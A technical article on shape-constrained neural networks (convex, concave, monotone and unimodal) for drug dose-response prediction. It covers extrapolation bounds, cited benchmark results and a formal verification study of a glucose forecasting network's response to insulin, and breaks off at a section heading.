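The substitutions that keep a monotone network's weights non-negative, such as $v^2$, also work here. *Optimizing Functionals on the Space of Probabilities with Input Convex Neural Networks* (2021) describes replacing any weight in $W^{(\ell)}$ below $10^{-8}$ with $10^{-8}$ after each update. It also suggests adding a small multiple of the squared input, which makes the curve bend upwards everywhere. According to *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024), these networks can approximate any convex function as closely as desired with enough layers and neurons.

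### Partly convex, concave and monotone versions

The network above is convex in all its inputs jointly, which is rarely plausible for a patient's age, kidney function and other characteristics. Amos and colleagues therefore also designed a version that is convex in some inputs $u$, such as doses, and unrestricted in the others, $z$. An ordinary network processes $z$, and its layers set multipliers and shifts for the convex part:

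$$h^{(\ell+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(\ell)}\left[p^{(\ell)}(z) \circ h^{(\ell)}\right] + D^{(\ell)}\left[q^{(\ell)}(z) \circ u\right] + r^{(\ell)}(z)\right).$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Both $W^{(\ell)}$ and $p^{(\ell)}(z)$ must be non-negative, while $q^{(\ell)}(z)$ and $r^{(\ell)}(z)$ may have either sign. Since $z$ is fixed for any one patient, $p^{(\ell)}(z)$, $q^{(\ell)}(z)$ and $r^{(\ell)}(z)$ are constants and the earlier proof applies. They vary between patients, so the bottom of a U-shaped curve can lie at a different dose for each.

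A concave network is a convex one with its output negated. The earlier pain-relief curve with two reflected ReLU neurons is an example, since each reflected neuron is a negated ordinary one:

$$\min(0,\, u-20) = -\max(0,\, 20-u).$$

The concave curve is also increasing because its direct weights are negative before the negation. A convex network is increasing if its direct weights are non-negative. In *Data-Driven Particle Dynamics*, Hernández, Win and colleagues (2025) fixed the signs of the weights in this way to model a physical energy that must fall with volume, rise with entropy and be convex in both. They used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, as the activation function.

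Forecasts over several steps need some monotonicity even if the designer wants only convexity. A glucose model might predict five minutes ahead and then use that forecast as an input to predict the next five. A convex function of a convex function is guaranteed to be convex only if the outer one is non-decreasing. *Real-Time Machine-Learning-Based Optimization Using Input Convex Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2023) therefore also requires non-negative direct weights for multi-step forecasts, and *Input Convex Encoder-Only Transformer for Computationally Efficient Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that this further limits what the network can express. Strictly, the condition is needed only for the forecast that the model feeds back, so the weights on other inputs, such as the insulin dose, could have either sign.

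There are simpler convex models. A max-affine function takes the largest of several linear functions, like Sill's network with a single group and weights of any sign:

$$f(x) = \max_{j}\,(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

Its smooth counterpart is the log-sum-exp function,

$$f(x) = \tau \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\left(\frac{w_j \cdot x + b_j}{\tau}\right),$$

which exceeds the maximum by at most $\tau \log K$ and approaches it as $\tau$ shrinks. Amos and colleagues name a 2009 method by Magnani and Boyd, which fits sums of rectified linear functions, as the closest earlier work. It resembles one layer of their network, and they argue that extra layers allow a much richer set of curves.

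### Choosing a dose

Convexity is attractive for choosing doses because a convex cost has no false local minima. Suppose a search stops at a dose $u^*$ that is better than all nearby doses, while some distant dose $u'$ has a lower cost. Convexity then requires

$$f(\lambda u' + (1-\lambda)u^*) \le \lambda f(u') + (1-\lambda) f(u^*) < f(u^*), \quad 0 < \lambda \le 1.$$

A small enough $\lambda$ puts the dose on the left arbitrarily close to $u^*$, still with a lower predicted cost, which contradicts the assumption. So a search that only moves downhill finds the lowest predicted cost. Several doses can share that lowest cost if the curve has a flat bottom, as the potassium curve does between 4 and 5. *Learning Invariances with Generalised Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2022) gives conditions that exclude ties, chiefly an activation that is strictly convex and increasing, such as softplus. Training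 is no easier, because the training error is still not convex in the weights.

The computational gain is negligible for a single dose, because a program can try 100 doses and compare them. It matters when a program must make many decisions at once. An insulin plan with ten possible doses in each of 24 hours has $10^{24}$ versions. Engineers face the same problem when planning a building's heating and cooling. *Optimal Control Via Neural Networks* (Chen, Shi and Zhang, 2018) used convex networks for this task and reduced energy use by up to 20% compared with classic linear models.

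The objective has to be convex, and a convex prediction does not guarantee that. Suppose a network predicts glucose $f(u)$ as a convex function of the dose $u$, with target $t$. The penalty for high glucose, $\max(0, f(u)-t)$, is convex, but the penalty for low glucose, $\max(0, t-f(u))$, usually is not. If four equally spaced doses give 200, 120, 60 and 40 mg/dL and the target is 100, the shortfalls are 0, 0, 40 and 60. Their slope rises and then falls, so the penalty is not convex. Only a straight-line prediction makes both penalties convex in general. Otherwise the designer has to model the objective itself with the convex network.

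### The warfarin example

Li and Laber (2025), in *Exploiting Concavity Information in Contextual Bandit Optimization*, measured what a curvature constraint contributes when a program must learn good doses by trying them. In a contextual bandit, the program sees a patient's characteristics, chooses a dose, observes a noisy outcome and moves on to the next patient. Its regret is the total benefit lost by not giving each patient the best dose. One of their tests simulates dosing with warfarin, which slows blood clotting. With the dose $a$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and seven patient characteristics $x$, the benefit is

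$$f(a, x) = c(x) - 15\,(g(x) - 2a)^2.$$

The best dose is $g(x)/2$, and a dose 0.1 above or below it gives 0.6 points less benefit. The second derivative with respect to the dose $a$ is $-120$ for every patient, so the function is concave in $a$.

Li and Laber's model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, rather than a neural network. It represents the second derivative of each dose curve as a sum of non-negative functions multiplied by coefficients that are kept at or below zero, which makes the curve concave. It had the lowest regret of the methods compared, averaged across 25 runs of 1,500 rounds each. The other methods included neural-network bandits and the same model without the constraint. The second-best method imposed concavity only at a grid of doses.

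The test function is an exact parabola and involves no real patients, so the result shows how much a constraint can help when it is true. Li and Laber argue for concavity in real dosing on the grounds that the INR, the standard measure of clotting, rises linearly with dose, and that patients do best when it is close to a target. This is the straight-line case in which penalties on both sides of the target are convex. But they claim the linear relationship only within the safe dose range.

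In a separate simulation, they added random variation to concave functions to test what happens when the constraint is false. The table gives the regret after 500 rounds. The relaxed version allows slightly positive coefficients, up to 0.2. The last column shows the best unconstrained method in that comparison.

| Size of added variation, relative to the original function | Concave | Relaxed | Unconstrained |
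|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 111 | 160 |
| 5% | 124 | 115 | 169 |
| 10% | 181 | 143 | 178 |
| 25% | 539 | 424 | 209 |

The constraint reduced regret by more than a third when it held, and it still helped when violations were small. With a 25% violation, it multiplied regret by more than 2.5.

A curve can rise and then fall without being concave, although Li and Laber describe dose responses with this shape as concave. For example, benefits of 10, 20, 60, 20 and 10 at five equally spaced doses have a single peak, but they are not concave because the slope increases on the way up. Having a single peak is a weaker property called unimodality. In *Global Optimization Networks*, Zhao, Louidor and colleagues (2022) built networks that guarantee unimodality, and found that convex networks were often too rigid to locate a maximum. In a test of predicting which monarch in a dynasty would reign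 longest, the unimodal and unconstrained networks both predicted the sixth, while the convex network predicted the first. Another test used puzzles with 79 to 1,121 pieces to predict how many pieces the best-selling jigsaw puzzle would have. The convex and unconstrained networks both predicted zero, and the unimodal network predicted 230.

### The Hill curve

The Hill curve is a standard dose-response formula in pharmacology:

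$$E(u) = E_{\max}\,\frac{u^n}{EC_{50}^n + u^n}.$$

Here $E_{\max}$ is the largest possible effect, $EC_{50}$ is the dose that gives half of it, and the exponent $n$ sets the steepness. The hypothetical relief curve $0.9u/(u+20)$ from the first section is a Hill curve with $n = 1$. Measuring dose in multiples of $EC_{50}$, so that $x = u/EC_{50}$, and effect as a fraction of $E_{\max}$, the slope is

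$$\frac{n x^{n-1}}{(1+x^n)^2}.$$

If $n \le 1$, the numerator never rises with dose and the denominator always does, so the slope falls and the curve is concave. If $n = 2$, the slope is $2x/(1+x^2)^2$, which starts at zero, rises and then falls. Its derivative is

$$\frac{2 - 6x^2}{(1+x^2)^3},$$

which is zero at $x = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. The curve is convex below that dose and concave above it, and the effect there is a quarter of the maximum. For any $n > 1$ the inflection point satisfies $x^n = (n-1)/(n+1)$.

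So when $n$ exceeds 1, neither a convex nor a concave constraint holds over all doses. For example, if $n = 2$ and $EC_{50} = 20$ mg, then at doses of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 mg the true effect is 0%, 5.9%, 20%, 50% and 80% of the maximum. A concave network that matches the values at 0 and 20 mg must predict at least 12.5% at 5 mg, more than twice the true effect. A convex network that matches the values at 10 and 20 mg must predict at least 110% at 40 mg.

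A designer could constrain only part of the dose range, but the inflection point differs between patients. It is 11.5 mg when $EC_{50}$ is 20 mg and 34.6 mg when $EC_{50}$ is 60 mg. The training data may not reveal the problem. If every patient in a trial had an $EC_{50}$ near 20 mg and received at least 15 mg, concavity would hold throughout the training range but fail for a later patient who needed 5 mg. The monotonicity constraint avoids this problem because the Hill curve increases at every dose for every positive $n$.

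### The scale of the output

Many risk models compute a score $s$, the log-odds, and convert it to a probability with the logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. This function is increasing, so if the score never falls with dose, neither does the probability. Convexity does not survive in the same way. Suppose the score rises in a straight line with dose:

| Dose (mg) | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
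| 10 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 20 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 30 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 40 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 50 | 4 | 98.2% |

A straight line counts as both convex and concave, but the probabilities are neither. In general, with primes for derivatives with respect to dose,

$$p'' = p(1-p)\left[s'' + (1-2p)(s')^2\right].$$

A convex score guarantees a convex probability only where that probability is below 50%, and a concave score guarantees a concave probability only where it is above 50%.

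A curvature constraint therefore depends on the scale, and one that fails on one scale can hold on another. For a Hill curve that runs from 0 to 100%, the log-odds are $n \ln(u/EC_{50})$, which is concave in dose for every $n$. A concave network followed by a logistic output would suit the S-shaped curve with $n = 2$, which a network constrained to be concave on the probability scale cannot fit. The scale of the dose also matters, since the Hill curve with $n = 1$ is concave in milligrams but S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of the dose. Changing milligrams to grams, or standardising the dose, does not change whether the curve is concave.

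### The cost in accuracy

A convexity constraint can reduce accuracy even when the function being learned is convex. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) trained networks on 1,000 noisy observations of convex functions with two to five inputs. They compared input convex networks with unconstrained networks, networks trained with a penalty, and their own slack-variable method, which trains a second network alongside the first to discourage violations. The table shows the mean absolute error on the training data, averaged over five runs.

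| Inputs | Unconstrained | Penalty | Slack variables | Input convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.11 |

The noise alone would give an error of about 0.040, so the unconstrained network fitted the data almost as well as the true function would. The input convex network's error was about a third higher than the unconstrained network's with two inputs and two and a half times as high with five. Since the true functions were convex, a false constraint cannot explain the gap. Wiedemann and colleagues link it to the slow training of input convex networks. These errors were measured on the training data, so they don't show which network would predict best at new inputs.

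The unconstrained network, however, violated convexity at 38% of the test points with two inputs and at 96% with five. The penalty and slack-variable methods cut violations to well under 1%, but with four or five inputs neither eliminated them in any run. Only the input convex network had no violations in any run. Wiedemann and colleagues still recommend built-in constraints as the default where a suitable architecture exists.

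### Uses in medicine

Engineers have adopted convex networks widely. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) cites applications to buildings, power grids, gas networks, ground vehicles and ships. There appears to be no published input convex network that predicts a patient's response to a dose, though an exhaustive search might find one.

The nearest biomedical example is *Learning single-cell perturbation responses using neural optimal transport*, which uses input convex networks to predict how individual cells respond to a perturbation such as a drug. The method requires the networks to be convex in a cell's measurements, but this does not constrain the shape of a dose response. Zhao and colleagues mention the thyroid drug levothyroxine as a possible application of their unimodal networks but did not test this application. In *Debiased Machine Learning*,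 Chen, Cheng and Fang (2026) imposed monotonicity on networks in their study of mortality and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, but used convexity only in their study of wages and working hours.

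## What a shape constraint says about a curve beyond the data

A network with a built-in shape constraint keeps that shape at doses nobody has received, but many different curves share it. The economics paper *Monotone Treatment Response* (Manski, 1997) shows how far the shape alone narrows down an unseen response. It starts with one observation per person, the treatment received and the outcome. Many response curves pass through that point and have the assumed shape. The highest and lowest values of these curves at another treatment bound the person's outcome there, and averaging these bounds over people gives bounds on the population's average outcome.

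### One dose above the data

Suppose the highest dose in the data is 10 mg. At that dose 40% of patients have a toxic reaction, and the risk is rising by 3 percentage points per mg. Let $f(u)$ be the risk at a dose of $u$ mg, so that $f(10) = 0.40$ and $f'(10) = 0.03$. We want to know the risk at 15 mg.

If $f$ is monotone, the risk at 15 mg is at least 0.40, and its only upper limit is 1. If $f$ is also concave, its slope above 10 mg cannot exceed 0.03, so

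$$f(15) \le 0.40 + 0.03 \times 5 = 0.55.$$

If $f$ is convex instead, its slope cannot fall below 0.03, and the same line becomes a lower limit. A Lipschitz bound of 0.05 per mg caps the risk at $0.40 + 0.05 \times 5 = 0.65$, regardless of the slope at 10 mg.

| Assumptions | Lowest risk at 15 mg | Highest risk at 15 mg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Monotone | 0.40 | 1 |
| Monotone and concave | 0.40 | 0.55 |
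| Monotone and convex | 0.55 | 1 |
| Monotone, Lipschitz bound | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Monotone and convex, Lipschitz bound | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Narrowing these ranges requires a further assumption, because permitted curves can reach each end or come arbitrarily close to it.

The ranges also limit a network's error. If the network and the true curve are both monotone and concave, and have the same value and slope at 10 mg, they differ by at most 0.15 at 15 mg. If they share only monotonicity, they can differ by 0.60.

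The Lipschitz and concavity assumptions add less to monotonicity as the dose rises. The Lipschitz upper limit reaches 1 at 22 mg and the concave upper limit reaches 1 at 30 mg, and beyond those doses they add nothing. A risk curve with this slope at 10 mg cannot stay convex beyond 30 mg, because the convex lower limit reaches 1 at that dose and a probability cannot exceed 1.

### Errors inside the training range

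All these bounds assume the curve is right inside the training range. If the true risk at 10 mg is 0.50, the true risk at 15 mg is at least 0.50. A network that predicts 0.40 at 10 mg and 0.45 at 15 mg satisfies the constraint but is too low at both doses.

Extrapolation also magnifies sampling error. Suppose the slope comes from two groups of 100 patients each, with 25 toxic reactions at 5 mg and 40 at 10 mg. The line through the two rates gives 0.55 at 15 mg, but the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from 0.34 to 0.76. The concave upper limit is much less certain than it appears in the table.

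How doctors chose the doses matters too. For an outcome $y$ between $y_0$ and $y_1$, Okumura and Usui (2014), in *Concave-monotone treatment response and monotone treatment selection*, restate Manski's monotone bounds on the average outcome if everyone received treatment $t$:

$$\sum_{s \le t} E[y \mid z=s]\,P(z=s) + y_0 P(z>t) \;\le\; E[y(t)] \;\le\; \sum_{s \ge t} E[y \mid z=s]\,P(z=s) + y_1 P(z<t).$$

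Here $z$ is the treatment a person actually received. When $t$ is above the highest dose given, everyone has received less than $t$, so the bounds reduce to $E[y] \le E[y(t)] \le y_1$. With the two groups of 100, the lower limit at 15 mg is 0.325, the average over all 200 patients. To raise it to 0.40, one must assume that the patients who received 5 mg would have had the same risk at 10 mg as the patients who received 10 mg. Random assignment of doses would justify this assumption.

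The slope raises the same problem, because it compares two groups of people, while the constraint concerns how a higher dose affects the same people. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, warn against confusing two assumptions. Monotone treatment response means that each person's outcome never falls as their own treatment increases. Monotone treatment selection means that, at any given treatment level, people who received more treatment would have had outcomes at least as high, on average, as people who received less.

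Okumura and Usui proved that if both assumptions hold and the curves are concave, the line through the group averages is still a valid upper limit. In the example, monotone selection means the 10 mg patients would have had a risk of at least 0.25 at 5 mg. So their risk rises by at most 0.03 per mg between the two doses, and concavity prevents it from rising faster at higher doses.

The argument fails if doctors gave the higher dose to fitter patients. Suppose those patients would have had a risk of only 0.15 at 5 mg. Their risk would then have risen by 0.05 per mg, and it could reach 0.65 at 15 mg without violating concavity.

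Manski's own concave bound does not need a second group. If doses start at zero and risk cannot be negative, the average slope between 0 and 10 mg is at most 0.04 per mg. Under concavity, the slope above 10 mg cannot exceed that limit either, so the risk at 15 mg is at most 0.60. This bound is safer than 0.55, but it can be too loose to be useful. When Okumura and Usui estimated the effect of schooling on American wages, their upper limits were only 14% to 28% of those from Manski's bound.

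### Several inputs

With several constrained inputs, a new patient can be compared only with patients who are at least as high on every constrained input, or at least as low on every one. The free inputs must match exactly. If $x$ stands for the constrained inputs and $z$ now stands for the free ones, as in earlier sections, then

$$\max_{i:\; x_i \le x,\; z_i = z} f(x_i, z_i) \;\le\; f(x, z) \;\le\; \min_{i:\; x_i \ge x,\; z_i = z} f(x_i, z_i).$$

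Suppose risk rises with both dose and age, and a 70-year-old on 10 mg has a risk of 0.40. A 75-year-old on 15 mg must then have a risk of at least 0.40. We can't infer whether a 60-year-old on 15 mg has a higher or lower risk than 0.40, because that patient is younger but takes a higher dose. Twinam (2014), in *Complementarity and Identification*, points out that Manski's monotone bounds extend to several treatments at once, although some pairs of treatments can't be ordered.

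Such pairs soon become the great majority. Take two random patients from the same population, with $k$ independent, continuous constrained inputs. The first patient is lower on any one input with probability ½, and so lower on all of them with probability $2^{-k}$. The chance of being higher on all of them is the same, so the two are comparable with probability

$$2^{-k} + 2^{-k} = 2^{1-k}.$$

The chance that two patients are comparable is 1 in 2 for two inputs, 1 in 64 for seven and about 1 in 524,000 for twenty. With seven inputs and 1,000 training patients, a new patient is comparable with about 16 of them on average.

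Extreme patients can be compared with more people, but nearly all of those people have lower values. A patient who exceeds 90% of the population on each of seven independent inputs is higher on all seven than 48% of people ($0.9^7$), while only one person in ten million is higher than this patient on all seven. The data can therefore supply a lower limit on the patient's risk but almost never an upper one. More pairs are comparable when inputs tend to rise together, as many measures of severity do. A single continuous free input removes every comparison, because no two patients match on it exactly. A network can still learn from patients with similar values, but this relies on the curve changing smoothly with the free input, which monotonicity does not guarantee.

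An assumption about how inputs combine can help with combinations missing from the data. Twinam studies supermodularity, which means that raising one input never reduces the effect of raising another. For two drugs it requires

$$f(\text{A and B}) \ge f(\text{A}) + f(\text{B}) - f(\text{neither}).$$

Suppose the risk of a side effect is 0.10 with neither drug, 0.20 with drug A and 0.25 with drug B. If each drug strengthens the other's effect, the risk with both is at least 0.35. Monotonicity alone guarantees only that it is at least 0.25. If each drug weakens the other's effect, the risk with both is at most 0.35.

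This calculation needs three risks that apply to the same population, which a randomised trial could supply. Twinam proved that when people choose their own treatments and each person's outcome is known under only one treatment, supermodularity narrows the bounds on some treatment effects but not on the average outcomes.

### How each design continues the curve

Training data cannot determine which of the permitted curves is right. According to *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), infinitely many processes can agree within any chosen tolerance throughout a finite training range and still differ by any amount outside it. The paper compares, for example, $\sin x$ with its ninth-degree polynomial approximation. The two nearly coincide between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but at $2\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12.

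A shape constraint limits how much curves that fit the data can disagree beyond it. The architecture and training then determine which of the remaining curves the network learns. The next table shows four monotone continuations of the toxicity curve. All of them pass through 0.40 at 10 mg, with a slope of 0.03 just below that dose.

| Continuation above 10 mg | 15 mg | 20 mg | 30 mg | 40 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
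| Flat, as in a lattice clipped at 10 mg | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Levelling off at 0.50, as saturating units can | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Straight, as in a ReLU network | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Straight in the log-odds, as in a ReLU network with a logistic output | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Above 30 mg, the third curve predicts impossible probabilities, which monotonicity does not prevent. For toxicity, the first two curves are the dangerous ones, even if they seem cautious, because they predict little or no extra harm from doubling or quadrupling the dose.

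A ReLU network's curve eventually becomes a straight line because each neuron has a single bend, and the slope is constant beyond the last bend. That bend may lie above the highest training dose, as in the earlier two-neuron example, so the straight part need not begin where the data end. The Lipschitz design also ends in a straight line, because its sorting activation stops changing the order of its inputs far from the data. Tree ensembles, a common alternative to networks in credit scoring, become flat, so two cases far beyond the training data can receive the same score even if one is much more extreme.

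Xu and colleagues proved in 2021 that ReLU networks approach a straight line in every direction from the origin, so the networks can extrapolate a linear relationship but not most curved ones. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) compared ReLU with two other activations by training unconstrained networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3 and testing them outside that range. All of the networks fitted well within the training range.

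The ReLU network continues at roughly the slope it has learned at the edge, along a line close to $6x - 9$. This gives 27 at $x = 6$, where the true value is 36. The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the highest value in its training range was 9. A saturating network can therefore keep changing well beyond the data before it goes flat. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, grew roughly linearly on both sides. At $x = 200$ the GELU network gave about 1,100, and the true value is 40,000. (GELU dips slightly before it rises, so it would break the monotonicity proof for networks with non-negative weights.)

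Rocha and colleagues also describe when a ReLU network extrapolates correctly. The true relationship must consist of straight pieces, and all its bends must lie inside the training range. The function $|x|$ meets both conditions when the training data cover both sides of zero, and a network trained on such data extrapolates with essentially no error. For a dose response, the last change in slope would have to occur below the highest dose in the data, and a monotonicity constraint does not make that more likely.

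Kang and colleagues, cited by Rocha and colleagues, found on eight datasets that the predictions of some networks with many inputs drift towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best single prediction for the whole training set. A monotone network whose predicted risk cannot fall as the dose rises cannot drift back down in this way. If it predicts a risk of 0.40 at 10 mg and the average risk in the training data is 0.20, it must predict at least 0.40 at every higher dose.

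Other assumptions can constrain extrapolation more tightly than shape does. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that a power series describes them around every point. It also cites a growing body of work in which networks trained on scientific problems predicted well much further from their data than pessimistic guarantees imply. Networks can therefore extrapolate well without a shape constraint, but this depends on properties of the true function that may not be apparent from a clinical dataset.

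### Measured accuracy outside the training range

Kitouni and colleagues tested their monotone Lipschitz design on samples of $\log x$ whose noise grew with $x$. They removed the data from either the end or the middle of the range and trained each model from ten random initializations. Beyond the data, the last one or two noisy points largely determined the unconstrained networks' predictions, and some of the curves turned downwards. The constrained networks kept rising or stayed level, even when the last points sloped downwards.

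The experiment confirms that the shape holds, but Kitouni and colleagues give only plots, without error figures. They also imposed monotonicity and the slope limit together, so the results do not show which produced the smoother curves. The slope limit was also loose. With $\lambda = 1$, their formula allows slopes from 0 to 2, while the true slope of $\log x$ at $x = 10$ is 0.1.

Haider, de Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models*, measured errors for models that are explicit formulas rather than networks. Most of their methods used genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate formulas and keeps the ones that fit best. The others fitted polynomials. They tested the methods on known equations, mostly from physics textbooks, and derived constraints such as "rises with this variable" from those equations. To test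 extrapolation, they trained on the middle of each variable's range and tested near the edges.

The next table gives the number of problems on which the best constrained method had a lower, equal or higher error than the best unconstrained one. At 100% noise, the noise varies as much as the true values do.

| Noise in training data | Inside the training range: lower / equal / higher | Outside the training range: lower / equal / higher |
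|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 6 / 5 | 0 / 4 / 12 |
| 10% | 12 / 0 / 1 | 7 / 0 / 9 |
| 30% | 9 / 0 / 4 | 5 / 1 / 10 |
| 100% | 10 / 0 / 3 | 10 / 0 / 6 |

Haider and colleagues found no convincing evidence for their expectation that constraints would help most with extrapolation. With noisy data, constraints helped more often inside the training range than outside it. The comparison slightly favours the constraints, because it sets the best of five constrained methods against the best of only three unconstrained ones.

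Individual problems show very large effects in both directions that are not visible in the averages. The next table gives the extrapolation errors on three problems with 10% noise. Always predicting the mean of the test values would give an error of 100.

| Problem | Genetic programming | With constraints | Polynomial | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pagie | 79 | 20 | 388,000 | 63 |
| Kotanchek | 39 | 265 | 92 | 14 |
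| UnwrappedBall | 219 | 836 | 106 | 561 |

The constraints helped most where the unconstrained model extrapolated badly. High powers in a polynomial can grow very large just outside the data, and the constraints prevented this on the Pagie problem. A ReLU network extrapolates linearly, so the constraints have less of this kind of error to remove.

The failures probably come from the search for a formula. To check a constraint, the software calculates a range that is certain to contain the slope. That range can be too wide, so the software may reject a formula that satisfies the constraint. Haider and colleagues had already suggested that such rejections slow the search. On the Kotanchek problem, all four constrained versions of genetic programming had the same error to two decimal places, which suggests that they settled on the same poor formula, possibly a constant, which every monotonicity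 constraint permits. Building the constraint into a network avoids these rejections but can obstruct learning in other ways, as the training difficulties of convex and sigmoid networks show.

*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* tests neural networks on simulated histories of financial exposure. One test multiplied every exposure in the test data by eight but left the outcomes unchanged, as if the inputs were in the wrong units. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it.

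| Model | Original test data | Exposures multiplied by eight |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone recurrent network | 0.854 | 0.815 |
| Monotone network on fixed summaries | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| Unconstrained recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.853 | 0.800 |
| Unconstrained recurrent network (simple) | 0.852 | 0.736 |

The monotone recurrent network lost less accuracy than the two unconstrained ones. The constraint may not explain the whole difference, because this network also has a much simpler memory that holds only a running average and a running maximum. The network that takes fixed summaries as input, such as the total and the maximum, lost no accuracy. Multiplying every history by eight leaves the histories in the same order on each summary, and a monotone score largely preserves that order.

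The advantage nearly disappeared when the shift affected only some cases. When a random half of the test histories were tripled, the AUC fell to 0.775 for the monotone recurrent network and to between 0.767 and 0.774 for the others. A monotone model never lowers a case's score when its history is tripled, so low-risk cases with tripled exposures moved ahead of high-risk cases with unchanged ones. The same could happen in a hospital if one of two laboratories reported a marker in different units.

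Even where the ranking was preserved, the predicted probabilities became less accurate. The inputs had grown while the outcomes stayed the same, and a monotone model cannot lower its predicted risk as inputs grow.

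## Insulin and glucose: a sign constraint checked by formal verification

In the founding study on verifying a glucose network's response to insulin, Kushner and colleagues (2020) trained three networks and systematically searched each one for an input at which more insulin raised the glucose forecast. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) knew of only one earlier formal check on the learned part of an artificial pancreas, a 2019 conference version of the same work by Kushner and colleagues.

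### How meals can teach the wrong sign

People with type 1 diabetes usually take a large dose of insulin just before they eat. The meal soon raises their glucose, but the insulin lowers it only 60 to 120 minutes later, so a forecast one hour ahead often falls during the rise. The networks in the study had no meal data, which patients log unreliably, so they could reduce their error by treating a large dose as a sign that glucose was about to rise.

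This works for forecasting as long as large doses keep coming with meals. It fails when a program must predict the effect of giving extra insulin without food. A model can learn the right sign from correction doses, which people take to lower high glucose, because glucose usually falls after them. But these doses tend to be smaller than meal doses.

Kushner and colleagues proposed this explanation but did not test it. They had also removed data with a logged meal between the input readings and the predicted value, which should have eliminated many of the misleading examples. Unlogged meals would have remained, as would the pattern described earlier, in which people and pumps give more insulin when glucose is already high or rising. Retraining the networks with reliable meal records would help separate these two causes.

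### Three networks with almost the same error

The data came from the observation period of a clinical trial, in which people aged 11 to 57 wore a glucose sensor and an insulin pump for about 38 days each. The paper gives the number of participants as 24 in one place and 29 in another. Each network took as input seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses, five minutes apart.

The plain network had two hidden layers of eight ReLU neurons. In the split network, some first-layer neurons received only glucose and the others only insulin, and the second layer combined them. This imitates physiological models, which first add up recent doses into insulin on board.

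The third network added sign constraints to the split design. Its first-layer weights were non-positive for insulin and unconstrained for glucose, and the weights in all later layers were non-negative. Whenever a training step gave a constrained weight the wrong sign, the software set it to zero. This network's forecast cannot rise as insulin increases, whatever the input, by the earlier argument for sign-constrained weights.

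| Forecasting method | Root-mean-square error (mg/dL) | Forecasts within 20% of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 46 | 63% |
| Split network | 47 | 62% |
| Split network with sign constraints | 46 | 61% |
| Repeating the latest reading | 56 | 58% |

These figures give little reason to prefer any of the three networks. Nearly all the recorded insulin values were small background deliveries, so the insulin inputs barely varied between examples. A network could respond wrongly to insulin and still lose very little accuracy on average.

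### Searching for a violation

A smooth function never rises with a dose if its slope in that dose is never positive. ReLU networks have bends, where the slope is undefined, so Kushner and colleagues compared outputs instead. They placed two identical copies of a network side by side and gave both the same inputs, except that one insulin dose was slightly higher in the second copy. Let $F(g, i)$ be the forecast from glucose readings $g$ and doses $i$, and let $e_j$ be a list with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The search solves

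$$\max_{g,\,i,\,\varepsilon}\; F(g,\, i + \varepsilon e_j) - F(g,\, i), \qquad 0 \le \varepsilon \le 0.1.$$

The difference is zero when $\varepsilon = 0$, so the maximum is never negative. If the maximum is zero, no increase of up to 0.1 units raises the forecast anywhere in the region searched. Larger increases within the region can't raise it either, because they can be split into steps of at most 0.1 units. If the maximum is positive, the solution is a counterexample. The researchers repeated the search for each of the seven doses.

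Trying many random inputs could find a violation but could never prove that none exists. Mixed-integer linear programming can do both. It maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. To fit a ReLU neuron into this form, suppose its weighted sum $s$ always lies between $L$ and $U$, and give the neuron a switch $k$ that is either 0 or 1. The constraints

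$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge s, \qquad y \le Uk, \qquad y \le s - L(1-k)$$

then force the output $y$ to equal $\max(0, s)$. When $k=1$, the second and fourth constraints give $y = s$. When $k=0$, the first and third give $y=0$.

Two copies of the plain network together contain 32 hidden neurons, so the switches have $2^{32}$ settings, about 4.3 billion. The solver avoids trying them all by estimating the best difference that a whole group of settings could produce and discarding the group if that is no better than one it has already found.

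The search also needs a stated region of inputs. Besides the earlier limits of 40 to 400 mg/dL for glucose and 5 units for the tested dose, the researchers limited changes in glucose to 25 mg/dL in five minutes. They restricted the other six doses to between 0 and 0.1 units because two large doses within half an hour would be unusual. A proof over this region does not cover a patient who takes two large doses ten minutes apart.

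The result of verification can depend on the region searched. The two-neuron network from earlier, with $w = -15$, predicted that glucose would fall by 20 mg/dL after 3 units of insulin but rise by 20 mg/dL after 5. A search from 0 to 3 units would prove that predicted glucose never increases with the dose in that range, but extending the search to 5 units would find a counterexample.

### What the search found

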